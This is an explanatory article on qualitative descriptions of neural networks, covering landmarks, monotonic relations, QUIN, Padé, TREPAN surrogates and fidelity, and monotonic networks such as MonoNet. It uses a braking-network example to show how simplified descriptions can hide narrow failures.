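# Qualitative descriptions of neural network behaviour and the detail they lose

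## What does it mean to describe a neural network qualitatively?

A qualitative description of a neural network restates what the network does in terms a person can follow. It may sort sensor readings into "low" and "high", describe an output as rising whenever a certain input rises, or list a few if-then rules. Researchers have written such descriptions for networks that predict faults in trains, diagnose heart disease and control elevators. Each description is easier to read than the network because it omits details, and its usefulness depends on which details it omits.

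A trained network is a function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. It computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero if the sum is negative and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

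The weights determine everything the network will do, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about its behaviour. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, called the models that networks learn "notoriously difficult to understand". Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza (2025), in *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis*, trained a network to predict faults in the air supply of a metro train. The network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units and a single output, but it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers alone. No single weight represents a rule like "hot oil means a fault". Each weight's contribution depends on whether the unit it feeds is above zero, which depends on the other weights and the rest of the input.

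### Categories and directions

Qualitative abstraction replaces numbers with coarser descriptions. It can either divide a variable's range into a few named intervals or replace a numerical function with a statement of whether it rises or falls. Bratko (1994), in *Machine Learning and Qualitative Reasoning*, illustrated both with a container filling with water. A table of water levels (0.01 m, 0.23 m and 0.31 m at three, four and five seconds) becomes "between zero and top, and increasing". The formula Amount = 2.5 × Level + 0.7 × Level² becomes Amount = M+(Level), where M+ means that the amount rises whenever the level rises. This removes both coefficients, so the description no longer distinguishes this container from one of a different shape.

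The version with intervals has an exact definition, which Deé-Lukács and colleagues give for a single variable. Let X be the range of the variable. Cut X into intervals I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ that do not overlap and that together cover all of X. The interval-membership function mb then assigns each value to its interval:

mb(x) = Iᵢ if and only if x lies in Iᵢ.

Each interval gets its own name, which all values in it share. The thresholds at which the name changes are called landmarks. In the metro data, a rule-learning program produced the condition "Reservoirs ≤ 7.98", where Reservoirs is a sensor reading. The number 7.98 becomes a landmark that divides the readings into LOW and HIGH. Readings of 2.00 and 7.97 are then both LOW, while 7.99 is HIGH.

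With several variables, inputs that have the same name for every variable form a cell. Three variables with two names each make eight cells, each a box in input space. A description that uses only the names must give the same output for every input in a cell, although the network may produce many different outputs there.

The basic description by direction is a monotonic relation, in which the output only rises, or only falls, as one input increases and the others stay fixed. It can cover an input's entire range in a few words, without dividing that range into parts. It gives no amounts, so the same description can fit a network whose output barely changes with an input and one whose output changes sharply.

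### Origins in qualitative physics

Both kinds of abstraction come from research in the 1980s on how people, and programs, might reason about physical systems without solving equations. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, observed that a list of the exact value of every variable at every instant is complete but gives little insight into how a system works. They let each variable take only a few values, usually +, − or 0, and wrote physical laws in terms of directions of change. Their law for a valve is

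∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0,

where P is the pressure across the valve, A the open area, Q the flow, and ∂ marks the direction in which each is changing. If the area is growing and the flow is constant, the pressure must be falling, whatever the rest of the machine is doing.

A description that records only whether quantities rise or fall can lose too much. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, pointed out that a program with only this information can work out that a kettle on a lit stove will heat up, but not that it will boil. For that it needs a landmark, the boiling point. Forbus also wrote, "Not all approximations are good qualitative descriptions", and his relevance principle requires the distinctions in a description, including its landmarks, to matter to the reasoning at hand. Suppose a description puts the temperature of a pan of water between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. Widening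 the interval to 70–85 doesn't change what could be happening in the pan, but widening it to 70–220 does, because the water might now be boiling.

The relevance principle is harder to satisfy for a neural network than for a pan of water, where physics determines the boiling point. The landmark at 7.98 came from a program that fitted rules to data, and the engineers named the intervals on either side of it afterwards. Such a threshold helps sort the training examples, but the network does not necessarily start to behave dangerously there.

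Kuipers (1986), in *Qualitative Simulation*, described the state of a variable by combining its position among landmarks with the direction in which it is moving. One of his examples is a U-tube, two tanks joined at the bottom, with extra water poured into tank A. His program, QSIM, predicts that the level in A then falls, the level in B rises, and both settle higher than they were before the water was added. It does not calculate how high the water ends up or how long it takes to settle. QSIM can also add landmarks as it runs. Kuipers showed that this is necessary because, without new landmarks, a description can fail to distinguish between an oscillation that grows, one that dies away and one that stays the same.

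By the early 1990s, programs were learning qualitative models from examples. Bratko's review covers several of these programs, including QuMAS, which learned a large part of a qualitative model of the heart. They described the system that produced the data, whereas Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes the trained network itself. Their program, TREPAN, queries a network and builds a decision tree from its outputs, without needing access to the weights.

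The older vocabulary is still in use. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) extracts statements of monotonic influence from a probability distribution over diagnoses and patient features. Its test for these statements includes a small slack term, ε, so a statement can pass even if the data slightly violate it. A reader who sees only "rises with" in an extracted description therefore cannot tell whether the relationship always holds or has small violations.

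### Surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a rule list or a decision tree, that stands in for the network when people reason about it. Its fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which its output agrees with the network's. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the truth.

Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy and fidelity on held-out test examples. On heart disease data, the network classified 84.5% of cases correctly and TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree classified 87.6% correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7%, so it described the biology better than it described the network. A surrogate with perfect fidelity, by contrast, reproduces every mistake the network makes, which is useful to anyone who wants to find those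 mistakes.

Papers differ in how they use the terms "accuracy" and "fidelity". Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish the two, whereas *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses both to mean agreement with the model being explained. A reported "accuracy" of 95% may therefore involve no comparison with the truth. The same network and surrogate could also score quite differently depending on which inputs are used to measure agreement. Craven and Shavlik used test cases, which cluster where real patients do, while a toy example in *Understanding surrogate explanations* uses an even grid of points across the range of the data.

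Comprehensibility is how well people can use a description to predict or check what the network does. Measuring it takes an experiment with people, but researchers have often counted the description's parts instead. Craven and Shavlik called the comprehensibility of a tree "problematic to measure" and used its size, but which trees were smaller depended on what was counted. On the heart data, trees from their program, TREPAN, averaged 11.8 decision points, against 17.5 for trees that a standard program, C4.5, had learned directly from the data. But TREPAN's decision points can combine several conditions, and its trees had more symbols in them, 20.8 against 17.5. Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the works they reviewed included real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

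A tidy description may not be a clear one. Bratko reports that medical experts in the heart project often found complete and consistent machine-made descriptions less meaningful than human-written ones that were sometimes redundant or even inconsistent. The experts wanted descriptions that were simplified and connected to what they already knew.

### Which inputs a description covers

A global description is meant to cover the network's behaviour as a whole, while a local description covers one input and its neighbourhood. Local descriptions can be much simpler. *Understanding surrogate explanations* explains this geometrically: a straight line can closely follow a short stretch of a winding boundary between two classes, but not the whole boundary. However, a local description gives no information about inputs further away, and it is still an approximation within its neighbourhood. *Beyond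 Linear Surrogates* (2025) estimates the error by drawing 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius and measuring how much the surrogate's predicted probabilities differ from the original model's.

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) defines a global surrogate as one that approximates the original model on the whole training data. This is narrower than the word "global" suggests, because the training data is a finite set of examples and the surrogate may behave differently from the network on other inputs.

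A description fitted to samples is not guaranteed to hold for all inputs, unlike one that has been proved. Deé-Lukács and colleagues compare surrogates with abstract interpretation, a method for checking software that maps a program's concrete states to coarser abstract ones. Surrogates use a similar mapping, but without the guarantee. To make their decision-tree surrogate for the metro network cover every faulty sample, they retrained it ten times, each time giving more weight to the faults it had missed, but it still missed one of the 6,046 faulty samples.

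Kuipers proved that if QSIM starts from constraints abstracted from a differential equation, its output includes a behaviour that matches each solution of that equation. He also showed that any program of this type will sometimes predict behaviours that no real mechanism could produce. A description that includes every behaviour the system can show, and possibly some that it cannot, is called a sound over-approximation. A fitted description can also leave out behaviours that the system does show.

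### A braking network with a gap

A description that omits a detail can be dangerous. Suppose a network controls a vehicle's brakes. Its only input is the distance d to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 100 metres, and its output is a braking force from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The force is 1 − d/100 except between 40.00 and 40.05 metres, where it drops steeply to zero and recovers just as steeply. A few rectified linear units can produce this dip.

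An engineer who studies this network might write, "the nearer the obstacle, the harder it brakes." The description is global, anyone can understand it, and it is accurate for 99.95% of distances if every distance from 0 to 100 metres is equally likely. Read strictly, as a monotonic relation over all inputs, it is false, because the network brakes for an obstacle at 41 metres but not for one at 40.02. The description leaves out the only range where the network fails, which ordinary sampling would seldom find because it is five centimetres wide.

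## How can a network be described by which way its output moves?

The engineer's sentence about the braking network, "the nearer the obstacle, the harder it brakes", describes a monotonic relation. In symbols, this is Force = M−(Distance), where M−, the counterpart of M+, means that force falls whenever distance grows. A relation can also have several inputs, each with its own sign. For example, Z = M+,−(X, Y) means that Z rises with X when Y is fixed and falls with Y when X is fixed.

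If X and Y both rise but have opposite effects on Z, a qualitative relation doesn't determine which way Z moves, because it doesn't give the sizes of the effects. Žabkar, Vladušič and colleagues, in *Using Qualitative Constraints In Ozone Prediction*, call this qualitative ambiguity and note that it usually increases with the number of inputs. This is because two changing inputs both push the output the same way in two of their four combinations of up and down, while five all push it the same way in only two of 32.

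A single relation rarely fits a whole network, since an output may rise with an input in one region and fall with it in another. A qualitative tree therefore divides the inputs into regions. Each internal node tests one input against a threshold, such as X ≤ 0, and each leaf holds a monotonic relation for the inputs that reach it. An ordinary decision tree has the same structure but holds a class or a number in each leaf. Bratko and Šuc (2003), in *Qualitative Data Mining and Its Applications*, illustrate the qualitative kind with the function z = x² − y², whose tree has four leaves:

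| | y ≤ 0 | y > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **x ≤ 0** | z = M−,+(x, y) | z = M−,−(x, y) |
| **x > 0** | z = M+,+(x, y) | z = M+,−(x, y) |

This tree gives the right direction in every region. It would fit z = 100x² − y² equally well, although x affects z far more than y does in that function.

### QUIN and pairs of examples

Suc and Bratko (2001), in *Induction of Qualitative Trees*, introduced QUIN, a program that learns qualitative trees from numerical examples. QUIN compares examples in pairs and records whether each variable goes up, goes down or stays the same from one example to the other. Roselló, Sánchez and colleagues (2007), in *Learning Financial Rating Tendencies with Qualitative Trees*, explain that QUIN treats a change smaller than 1% of the variable's range as no change.

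QUIN then checks each candidate relation against the pairs. Take the relation z = M+,−(x, y) and three pairs of points from z = x² − y²:

- From (1, 1) to (2, 1), x rises, y stays the same and z rises from 0 to 3. The pair is consistent with the relation.
- From (1, 1) to (2, 3), x and y both rise and z falls from 0 to −5. The pair is ambiguous, because the relation would allow z to move either way.
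- From (−2, 1) to (1, 1), x rises, y stays the same and z falls from 3 to 0. The pair is inconsistent with the relation.

QUIN uses these counts to calculate an error-cost for the relation. This error is low when the relation makes many definite predictions that match the data, so both vague and wrong relations can score badly. For the same reason, QUIN favours relations with fewer inputs.

To build the tree, QUIN starts with all the examples and tries splitting them on every input at effectively every threshold. For each split, it finds the best relation for the examples on each side. It then picks the best split and repeats the process on both sides. In the example above, a split at x = 0 separates the points where z falls with x from those where it rises, which removes the inconsistency in the third pair.

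A tree with enough splits could fit almost anything, so QUIN chooses splits by minimum description length. It adds the length of the tree's encoding to the length of the encoding of its errors, and looks for the smallest total. A split is worth adding only if it shortens the encoding of the errors by more than it lengthens the encoding of the tree. Suppose QUIN had 1,000 evenly spread examples from the braking network, one of which lay in the five-centimetre gap. The relation M−(Distance) would be inconsistent with the pairs that join this example to a more distant one, which make up about 580 of the 499,500 pairs, or about 0.1%. QUIN also couldn't give the gap its own leaf, because a leaf with one example contains no pairs to support a relation.

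Bratko and Šuc used QUIN to study how people operate a crane. Several operators moved a container on a simulated crane from position 0 to position 60, as quickly as possible and with almost no swing at the end. Each recorded run contained 500 to 1,000 states. QUIN searched for relations between the trolley's velocity and three variables: the trolley's position, the angle of the rope and the speed at which that angle was changing.

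The tree for a cautious operator, S, has three leaves. Velocity rises with position up to 20.7, falls with position up to 60.1, and then depends on the rope's angle. S therefore sped up for about the first third of the distance, slowed down towards the goal and attended to the swing only at the very end. A bolder operator, L, finished 20 to 30% faster. L's tree also has three leaves, but its first relation, which applies up to position 29.3, already includes the angle and its rate of change. Bratko and Šuc conclude that L was counteracting the swing from early on.

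The trees show this difference clearly, but neither could drive a crane because they contain no velocities. In a related study of an industrial crane controller, the researchers had to add an optimisation step to turn QUIN's trees into numerical commands. The resulting controller was simpler than the original and performed as well, which suggests that the directions had captured most of the design.

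The tree also depends on the examples used to build it. Roselló and colleagues give the example of F(x, y) = x/(y² + 1). If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the effect of y changes direction when either variable crosses zero, so the tree needs several leaves. If both range from 3 to 7, one relation is enough: F rises with x and falls with y. An engineer who saw only the second tree would have no reason to expect the effect of y to change direction. The researchers also applied QUIN to company credit ratings and obtained different trees for Japanese and Canadian firms. They suggest this may be because one financial factor ranged only from about −0.07 to 0.1 among the Japanese firms, compared with −0.3 to 0.3 among the Canadian ones.

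QUIN's trees can also become too large to be useful. In *Induction of qualitative models using discrete Morse theory*, Žabkar, Jerše and colleagues gave it noise-free data on a pole balanced on a moving cart. QUIN produced a tree with 27 nodes, including 14 leaves, that fitted the data perfectly and without ambiguity. The tree that the researchers derived by hand from the equation of motion, with some approximation, had six leaves. QUIN's tree was larger partly because the direction of one of the effects changes along a curve close to an ellipse, while a tree that tests one variable at a time can only divide the space into rectangles.

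### Padé and the sign of the slope

Padé, a method from the same research group in Ljubljana, uses individual examples instead of pairs. It estimates the partial derivative at each example, which is the slope of the output as one input changes and the others stay fixed. It keeps only the sign of the slope because, as Žabkar, Možina and colleagues (2011) explain in *Learning Predictive Qualitative Models with Pade*, the size is hard to estimate precisely from data. Padé labels each example "+" or "−" (or "steady", if the evidence for a slope is weak), and any standard program for learning classifiers can then look for regions with the same label.

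Their introductory example is a pendulum. From measurements of its first swing, Padé and a tree learner derived that the period increases with the rope's length and doesn't depend on the bob's mass. The effect of the starting angle needed one split, because the period shortens as a negative angle rises towards zero and lengthens as a positive angle grows.

The simplest way to estimate a slope at a point x₀ is to take the nearest examples and fit the linear formula

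f(x) ≈ β₀ + β·(x − x₀),

giving less weight to examples further away. The coefficients in β are the estimated partial derivatives. Two refinements try to isolate one input at a time. One uses only examples in a narrow tube that runs through x₀ in the direction of that input, and the other uses pairs of nearby examples that differ mainly in that input.

In *Learning Qualitative Models from Numerical Data*, Žabkar, Možina and colleagues tested all three methods on functions whose true slopes are known. They drew 1,000 points with x and y between −10 and 10, estimated the signs of the slopes, and trained C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on those signs. The ranges below cover all three methods and their settings.

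| Function | Slope estimated | Correct signs at the examples | Correct signs from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | with respect to x | 91–99% | 98–100% |
| x³ − y | with respect to y | 54–97% | 60–100% |
| sin x sin y | partial derivatives | 72–89% | 51–58% |

The result for x³ − y shows how a strong input can hide the effect of a weak one. The slope with respect to y is −1 everywhere, while the slope with respect to x is 3x², which reaches 300 at the edge of the range, so even a small difference in x between neighbouring examples can outweigh the effect of y. Ordinary local regression got the sign for y right only a little over 70% of the time, yet the tree trained on those signs was 96 to 100% correct. The wrong signs were scattered among the right ones, so C4.5 treated them as noise and at best produced a single leaf with the correct answer.

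The tree made the description of sin x sin y worse. The slope with respect to x is cos x sin y, whose sign alternates between neighbouring rectangles, like the colours on a chessboard. The sampled range contains 56 of these rectangles, with about 18 examples in each on average. C4.5 chooses one split at a time, and almost any single split leaves a similar mixture of plus and minus signs on both sides. It therefore has little basis for making even a first split, although a large enough tree could represent the pattern. Comparing the tree with the estimated signs would reveal this failure immediately, because the two would disagree almost half the time.

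### Correcting noise and erasing exceptions

The researchers also added random noise to x² − y². At the highest noise level, which was comparable to the signal, local regression got 79.5% of the signs right and the tree got 92.2%. They achieved this robustness by requiring every leaf to contain at least 100 of the 1,000 examples.

This requirement would erase a small region where the sign is reversed. Suppose an output rises with an input for 980 examples and falls with it for the other 20, which lie close together. Any leaf that contains those 20 must contain at least 80 others, so its majority label is "+". The tree is correct for 98% of the examples but wrong for all 20 exceptions. A leaf of at least 100 examples needs at least 51 with a minus sign to be labelled "−", so no region with fewer reversed examples can appear in the tree. C4.5 cannot distinguish a few reversed signs caused by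 bad measurements from a real exception.

QING, a program by Žabkar, Jerše and colleagues, would erase different exceptions from C4.5, because its filter depends on the depth of a valley rather than on how many examples lie in it. QING finds the peaks, valleys and saddle points in the data, then cancels neighbouring pairs whose values differ by less than a chosen threshold. When 10% noise was added to f = xy, a high enough threshold removed the false peaks and recovered the correct description. The braking network's force drops by about 0.6 in the gap, so QING with a threshold of 0.1 would keep the gap if at least one example lay inside it. Among 1,000 distances drawn at random, there is a 61% chance that none falls in the gap. QING is also practical only for five inputs or fewer.

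### Reading directions from a trained network

For a trained network, there is no need to estimate slopes from scattered data. Backpropagation, the calculation used to adjust weights during training, can also give the exact slope of the output with respect to each input. In a network of rectified linear units, only units above zero contribute to it. Take a network with two such units:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 1.5·max(0, x − 1).

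At x = 0.5, only the first unit is above zero, so the slope is 2. At x = 3, both units are above zero, so the slope is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Measurements contain errors, so it is reasonable for a tree learner to override an odd sign among many that agree. A network always gives the same output for the same input, and its calculated slopes have no measurement error, so every sign the tree overrides is a real feature of the network. Some smoothing may still be useful, since a large network can have many tiny ripples that make no practical difference. But the reason Padé discards the size of the slope no longer applies, and the size could help to distinguish a harmless ripple from a dangerous drop.

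The braking network shows why the sign alone isn't enough. As the distance increases into the gap, the force falls, as M−(Distance) predicts, and the sign is wrong only where the force recovers. But the slope is unusually steep both where the force falls and where it recovers. Outside the gap, the force changes by 0.01 per metre, while inside it the force drops by 0.6 in less than five centimetres, more than a thousand times as steeply.

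Wotawa and Wotawa (2001) derived qualitative rules from a network that forecast ozone concentrations near the ground. They wanted to make the network's knowledge explicit so that people could use it as a starting point for modelling where no physical model was available. A qualitative simulator like QSIM could use some of the rules directly to generate possible future scenarios. Wieland, Wotawa and Wotawa (2002), in *From Neural Networks to Qualitative Models in Environmental Engineering*, extended the method to decision support. A network calculates only from inputs to outputs, but a planner may want to know which conditions would lead to a given ozone level. Monotonic rules can help because they can be read in both directions. If ozone rises with temperature and nothing else changes, a lower ozone level requires a lower temperature.

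The ozone study by Žabkar, Vladušič and colleagues applied QUIN directly to weather and pollution measurements from Slovenia, without a network. Its rules therefore describe the atmosphere, whereas rules from a forecasting network describe the network, including any mistakes it makes.

### When averages cancel

A common way to show a direction is a partial dependence plot. To draw one, an analyst takes a set of examples, replaces one input in all of them with the same value, runs the network on each altered example and averages the outputs. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. For N examples, the height of the curve at the value v is

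PD(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, otherᵢ),

where otherᵢ stands for the remaining inputs of example i.

The average can hide opposite effects. Imagine a network that predicts a patient's risk of a complication from the dose of a drug, and suppose that its predictions depend on which of two groups the patient belongs to:

| Dose | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Average, half in each group | Average, 99% in A and 1% in B |
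|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.596 |

When the two groups are the same size, the plot is flat, as if the dose had no effect, although a higher dose triples the predicted risk for group A and cuts it to a third for group B. When only 1% of patients are in group B, the plot rises from 0.204 to 0.596 and nearly matches the curve for group A alone. A doctor who relied on this plot would lower the dose to protect a patient in group B, but the network predicts that this would raise the patient's risk.

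A qualitative tree can represent this case with a single split, into Risk = M+(Dose) for group A and Risk = M−(Dose) for group B. It would find the split easily with groups of equal size, but with only 1% of examples in group B, a minimum leaf size could remove it. An analyst can also plot a separate curve for each example instead of the average. This shows the opposite slopes, as long as the examples include someone from group B and the reader notices one falling line among ninety-nine rising ones.

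### Networks with a guaranteed direction

Designers can also build a network so that a monotonic relation always holds, which is far more informative than finding that the relation holds for a sample. Suppose the braking force can never rise with distance, and tests show a force of 0.60 at 40 metres and 0.59 at 41. The force at every distance in between must then lie between those two values, so the two tests rule out a gap anywhere in that metre.

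Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019), in *MonoNet*, obtain such a guarantee by restricting the weights. The slope of a unit's output with respect to one of its inputs is

σ′(s) × W,

where s is the weighted sum entering the unit, W is the weight on that input and σ′ is the slope of the unit's fixed function. Most of the functions in common use never decrease, so σ′ is never negative. If W isn't negative either, the unit's output cannot fall as the input rises. A chain of such units has the same property, and so does a whole stack of layers. MonoNet keeps the weights positive by passing each one through the exponential function. Multipliers before and after these layers, which can be positive or negative, let each relation be either rising or falling.

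However, MonoNet's guarantee holds only from a chosen hidden layer to the output, because the earlier layers are unrestricted. If a hidden unit computes (x − 1)², the output can rise steadily with that unit while falling and then rising with x. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge this and interpret each hidden unit statistically, by ranking the training examples by the unit's value and looking at what the highest and lowest have in common. In a network that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000, one unit had high values mostly for women who had never married and low values mostly for married men. The predicted chance of a high income falls as this unit rises. The constraint guarantees that relation, but the description of what the unit represents only summarises tendencies in a sample.

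MonoNet was more accurate than both a decision tree and a simple scoring system on three of five datasets. On the income data it reached 84.3%, against 82.2% for the tree and 75.3% for the scoring system. On recognising poisonous mushrooms it reached 96.0%, while the scoring system made no errors. These comparisons don't measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy, which would require a network of the same size without it. In theory the reduction is small because the unrestricted early layers can do most of the computation, but this is also why MonoNet's guarantee covers so little.

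Restricting every layer would extend the guarantee to the inputs, but it would limit the network more. If all the units are rectified linear units and no weight is negative, the slope of the output can never decrease as an input rises. The two-unit network above has slopes of 0, 2 and 0.5, so its output never falls, yet the restriction would exclude it because of the weight of −1.5. Such a restricted network also cannot produce a response that rises and then levels off, which is common in medicine and engineering. Other kinds of unit avoid this limit.

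Certified monotonic networks allow negative weights and check the direction afterwards. During training, a penalty discourages slopes with the wrong sign at sampled points. A solver then searches for any input where the slope still has the wrong sign. It can do this because a network of rectified linear units has a constant slope within each region where the same units stay above zero. The two-unit network has three regions, which can be checked by hand. A network with 128 units, like the one for the metro train, could in principle have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of units above and below zero, although many cannot occur and a solver can exclude large groups of them at once. If the solver finds a violation, the engineers strengthen the penalty and train again. If it proves there is none, the relation holds for every input in the range it searched, including inputs that sampling would miss.

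Counterexample-guided training uses the violations a solver finds to retrain the network. For the braking network, the solver might find a force near 0 at 40.02 metres and a force of 0.59 at 41 metres. The engineers add corrected versions of these points to the training data, retrain the network and search again. Retraining can remove one violation and introduce another, so the process may never produce a network without violations. A solver can also enforce the relation while the network is in use, by replacing each output with the largest force that the network gives at that distance or any greater one. At 40.02 metres, this would raise the force to almost 0.6. The result is monotonic even if the network isn't, but every prediction requires a search, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle.

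A constraint can make predictions worse if it is false for the task. If a drug helps up to a certain dose and harms beyond it, a network that must be monotonic in the dose will be wrong either below that dose or above it. A correct constraint can improve predictions, especially with little data. Žabkar, Vladušič and colleagues sampled 20 points from y = x², used QUIN to find the falling and rising halves, and fitted a numerical model constrained to match them. Its average error was 0.12, against 0.32 for a standard local regression method without the constraint. On real ozone data their constrained model was again more accurate than the alternatives, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

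QUIN's monotonic relations are strict, so the output has to change whenever the input does. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use a weaker definition of monotonicity, which also allows the output to stay the same. A braking network that outputs zero force at every distance satisfies the weaker definition, because its output never rises as the distance grows.

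## How is a network turned into rules or a decision tree?

A monotonic relation gives the direction in which an output changes but not its value. Someone who needs to know when a network will report a fault can instead use a surrogate, usually a short rule list or an ordinary decision tree. To build one, an engineer chooses a set of inputs, runs the network on each, and fits a small model to the results. The fitting is standard machine learning, except that the labels are the network's outputs instead of real-world data.

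The fit has to balance agreement against size. If f is the network, g is a candidate surrogate and x₁, …, x_N are the chosen inputs, the aim is to find the g that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [g(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)] + λ × size(g).

The square bracket is 1 where the two models disagree and 0 where they agree, so the first term is the share of inputs on which they disagree, or one minus the fidelity. The size may be a count of rules, conditions or splits, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.001, a split is worth adding only if it reduces disagreement by at least 0.1 percentage points. Without this penalty, a tree could keep splitting until it matched every chosen input and was too large to read. Some programs set a maximum size instead. Trying several penalties or maximum sizes gives a curve of fidelity against size, which is one way to measure the lost detail.

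Suppose an engineer sorts the braking network's outputs into "hard" (a force above 0.5) and "soft". A tree with one split, at 50 metres, gives a different label from the network only inside the gap, on about 0.04% of distances. Two more splits would isolate the gap and remove the disagreement. At λ = 0.001, they would increase the penalty for tree size by 0.002 and reduce the disagreement by only 0.0004, so the best tree leaves the gap out even if the engineer's inputs include distances inside it.

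Finding the best tree is also hard. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) note in *dtControl 2.0* that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Most programs therefore choose one split at a time and never revisit it.

### TREPAN's extra questions

A program that learns a decision tree from a fixed set of examples runs short of them as the tree grows. If it starts with 300 patients and each split halves the group, fewer than 40 are left in each branch after three splits to choose the next one. TREPAN, a program by Craven and Shavlik, avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and using the network to label them.

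TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each split. If too few training examples reach that point in the tree, it generates more by drawing each input's value at random from that input's distribution in the training data. The new examples must satisfy every condition on the path from the top of the tree. If the path requires an age above 60, for example, every new patient is over 60.

TREPAN draws the value of each input feature separately, so it can pair an age of 75 with the maximum heart rate of a 25-year-old. The network will still label this patient, and TREPAN may use up splits describing behaviour that no real patient would trigger. The same queries can also reveal behaviour that never appears on the training data.

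TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions in an "m-of-n" test, which passes if at least m of n conditions hold. For example, one split can test for "at least two of fever, cough, and no rash", which takes five splits in a tree that tests one condition at a time.

To decide which part of the tree to extend next, TREPAN gives each unfinished node the score

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.005. One that receives 0.1% of inputs and is wrong on all of them scores only 0.001, so TREPAN extends it later, if at all. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes. It could also stop splitting a node once it was confident that at least 95% of the inputs there belonged to one class, which allows a leaf to contain a small exception.

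Across four datasets, TREPAN's trees gave the same answer as their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test cases. The reduction in size was largest on the task of recognising DNA that codes for proteins, where C4.5, trained directly on the data, produced a tree with 155 decision points. TREPAN's tree had 10 and was slightly more accurate, but its answer still differed from the network's on about one sequence in thirteen.

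### Reading rules off the weights

An older approach derives rules from the network's weights. For example, a hidden unit might have three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, with weights 4, 3 and 2, and switch on when their weighted sum exceeds 4.5. No single input is enough, but any two are, so the unit follows the rule "at least two of a, b and c". *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) reviews several such methods. One, by Fu, finds rules for each unit and then substitutes them into one another until they contain only the network's inputs and outputs.

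These rules are usually approximate because the units' outputs vary smoothly between 0 and 1, along a curve called a sigmoid, rather than switching on and off. In the example, b and c together exceed the threshold by 0.5, which gives an output of 0.62, while a alone falls short by 0.5 and gives 0.38. The rule replaces these outputs with 1 and 0, which exaggerates the difference passed to the next layer. With rectified linear units, "on" could mean 0.1 or 100, because their outputs have no upper limit.

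The number of input combinations to check is also a problem, since n yes-or-no inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Corbett-Clark describes how Setiono dealt with this on a DNA task by first pruning a network from 1,220 weights to 16. The 16 rules he then extracted were as accurate as the network, although equal accuracy doesn't measure their fidelity.

Before TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. Corbett-Clark reports that this took about a tenth as many operations as an exhaustive search on another DNA task, although the networks had no hidden layer. TREPAN extended the idea to networks of any design, and could in principle be applied to other opaque models. Its disadvantage is that each query reveals the network's output at only one point, whereas the weights determine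 its output everywhere.

### Choosing rules by column generation

A rule list can take the form "fault if (A and B) or (C and D and E)", where each bracket is a clause. Just 20 yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million possible clauses, and a readable list can contain only a few of them. Deé-Lukács and colleagues describe Boolean Rules via Column Generation, a method that chooses the clauses by mathematical optimisation.

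The method minimises the total number of errors, counting one for each positive example (such as a fault) that no clause covers and one for each time a clause covers a negative example. A healthy sample that satisfies three clauses therefore counts as three errors, although the list misclassifies it only once. The method limits the list's total complexity instead of using the penalty λ.

Solving the full problem would mean considering every possible clause, so the method builds up a small collection:

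1. It starts with a few simple clauses and solves an easier version of the problem, in which it can include a fraction of a clause, such as 0.4.
2. It uses the solution to search for a missing clause that would reduce the total error the most.
3. It adds this clause and solves the problem again, stopping when no missing clause would help.

The name comes from the solver's table of numbers, in which each clause is a column. The final fractional solution is as good as one computed from all million clauses. But a readable list must use whole clauses, and the best list made from the collection may be slightly worse than the best possible one. Unlike a tree program that never revisits a split, this method can drop an early clause when a better combination appears. Its result is optimal only for the examples it was given, and it describes a network only if those examples were labelled by that network.

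### From thresholds to landmarks

A finished rule list can be converted directly into a qualitative model. Deé-Lukács and colleagues collect every number that the rules compare a variable with, divide the variable's range at those numbers, and name the resulting intervals using knowledge of the machine. For example, 7.98 became the landmark between LOW and HIGH pressure in the air reservoirs of the metro train's compressor. Another of their rules compares the oil temperature with 66.6 and 70.225, which makes three intervals that an engineer might call cool, warm and hot. Combining the two pressure intervals with the three temperature intervals gives six cells.

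This conversion loses nothing that was in the rules. Each condition is either true or false throughout a cell, so the rules give the same output for every input in the cell. But people who see only the names lose information.

The names LOW and HIGH don't show how far a reading is from the landmark. If a slow leak reduces the pressure from 9.50 to 7.99, the name stays HIGH, but a further drop of 0.01 changes it to LOW. An operator who saw only the names would have no warning. The names also don't show where the landmark is. If engineers refitted the rules and the landmark moved to 7.40, a reading of 7.60 would change from LOW to HIGH without any change in the compressor.

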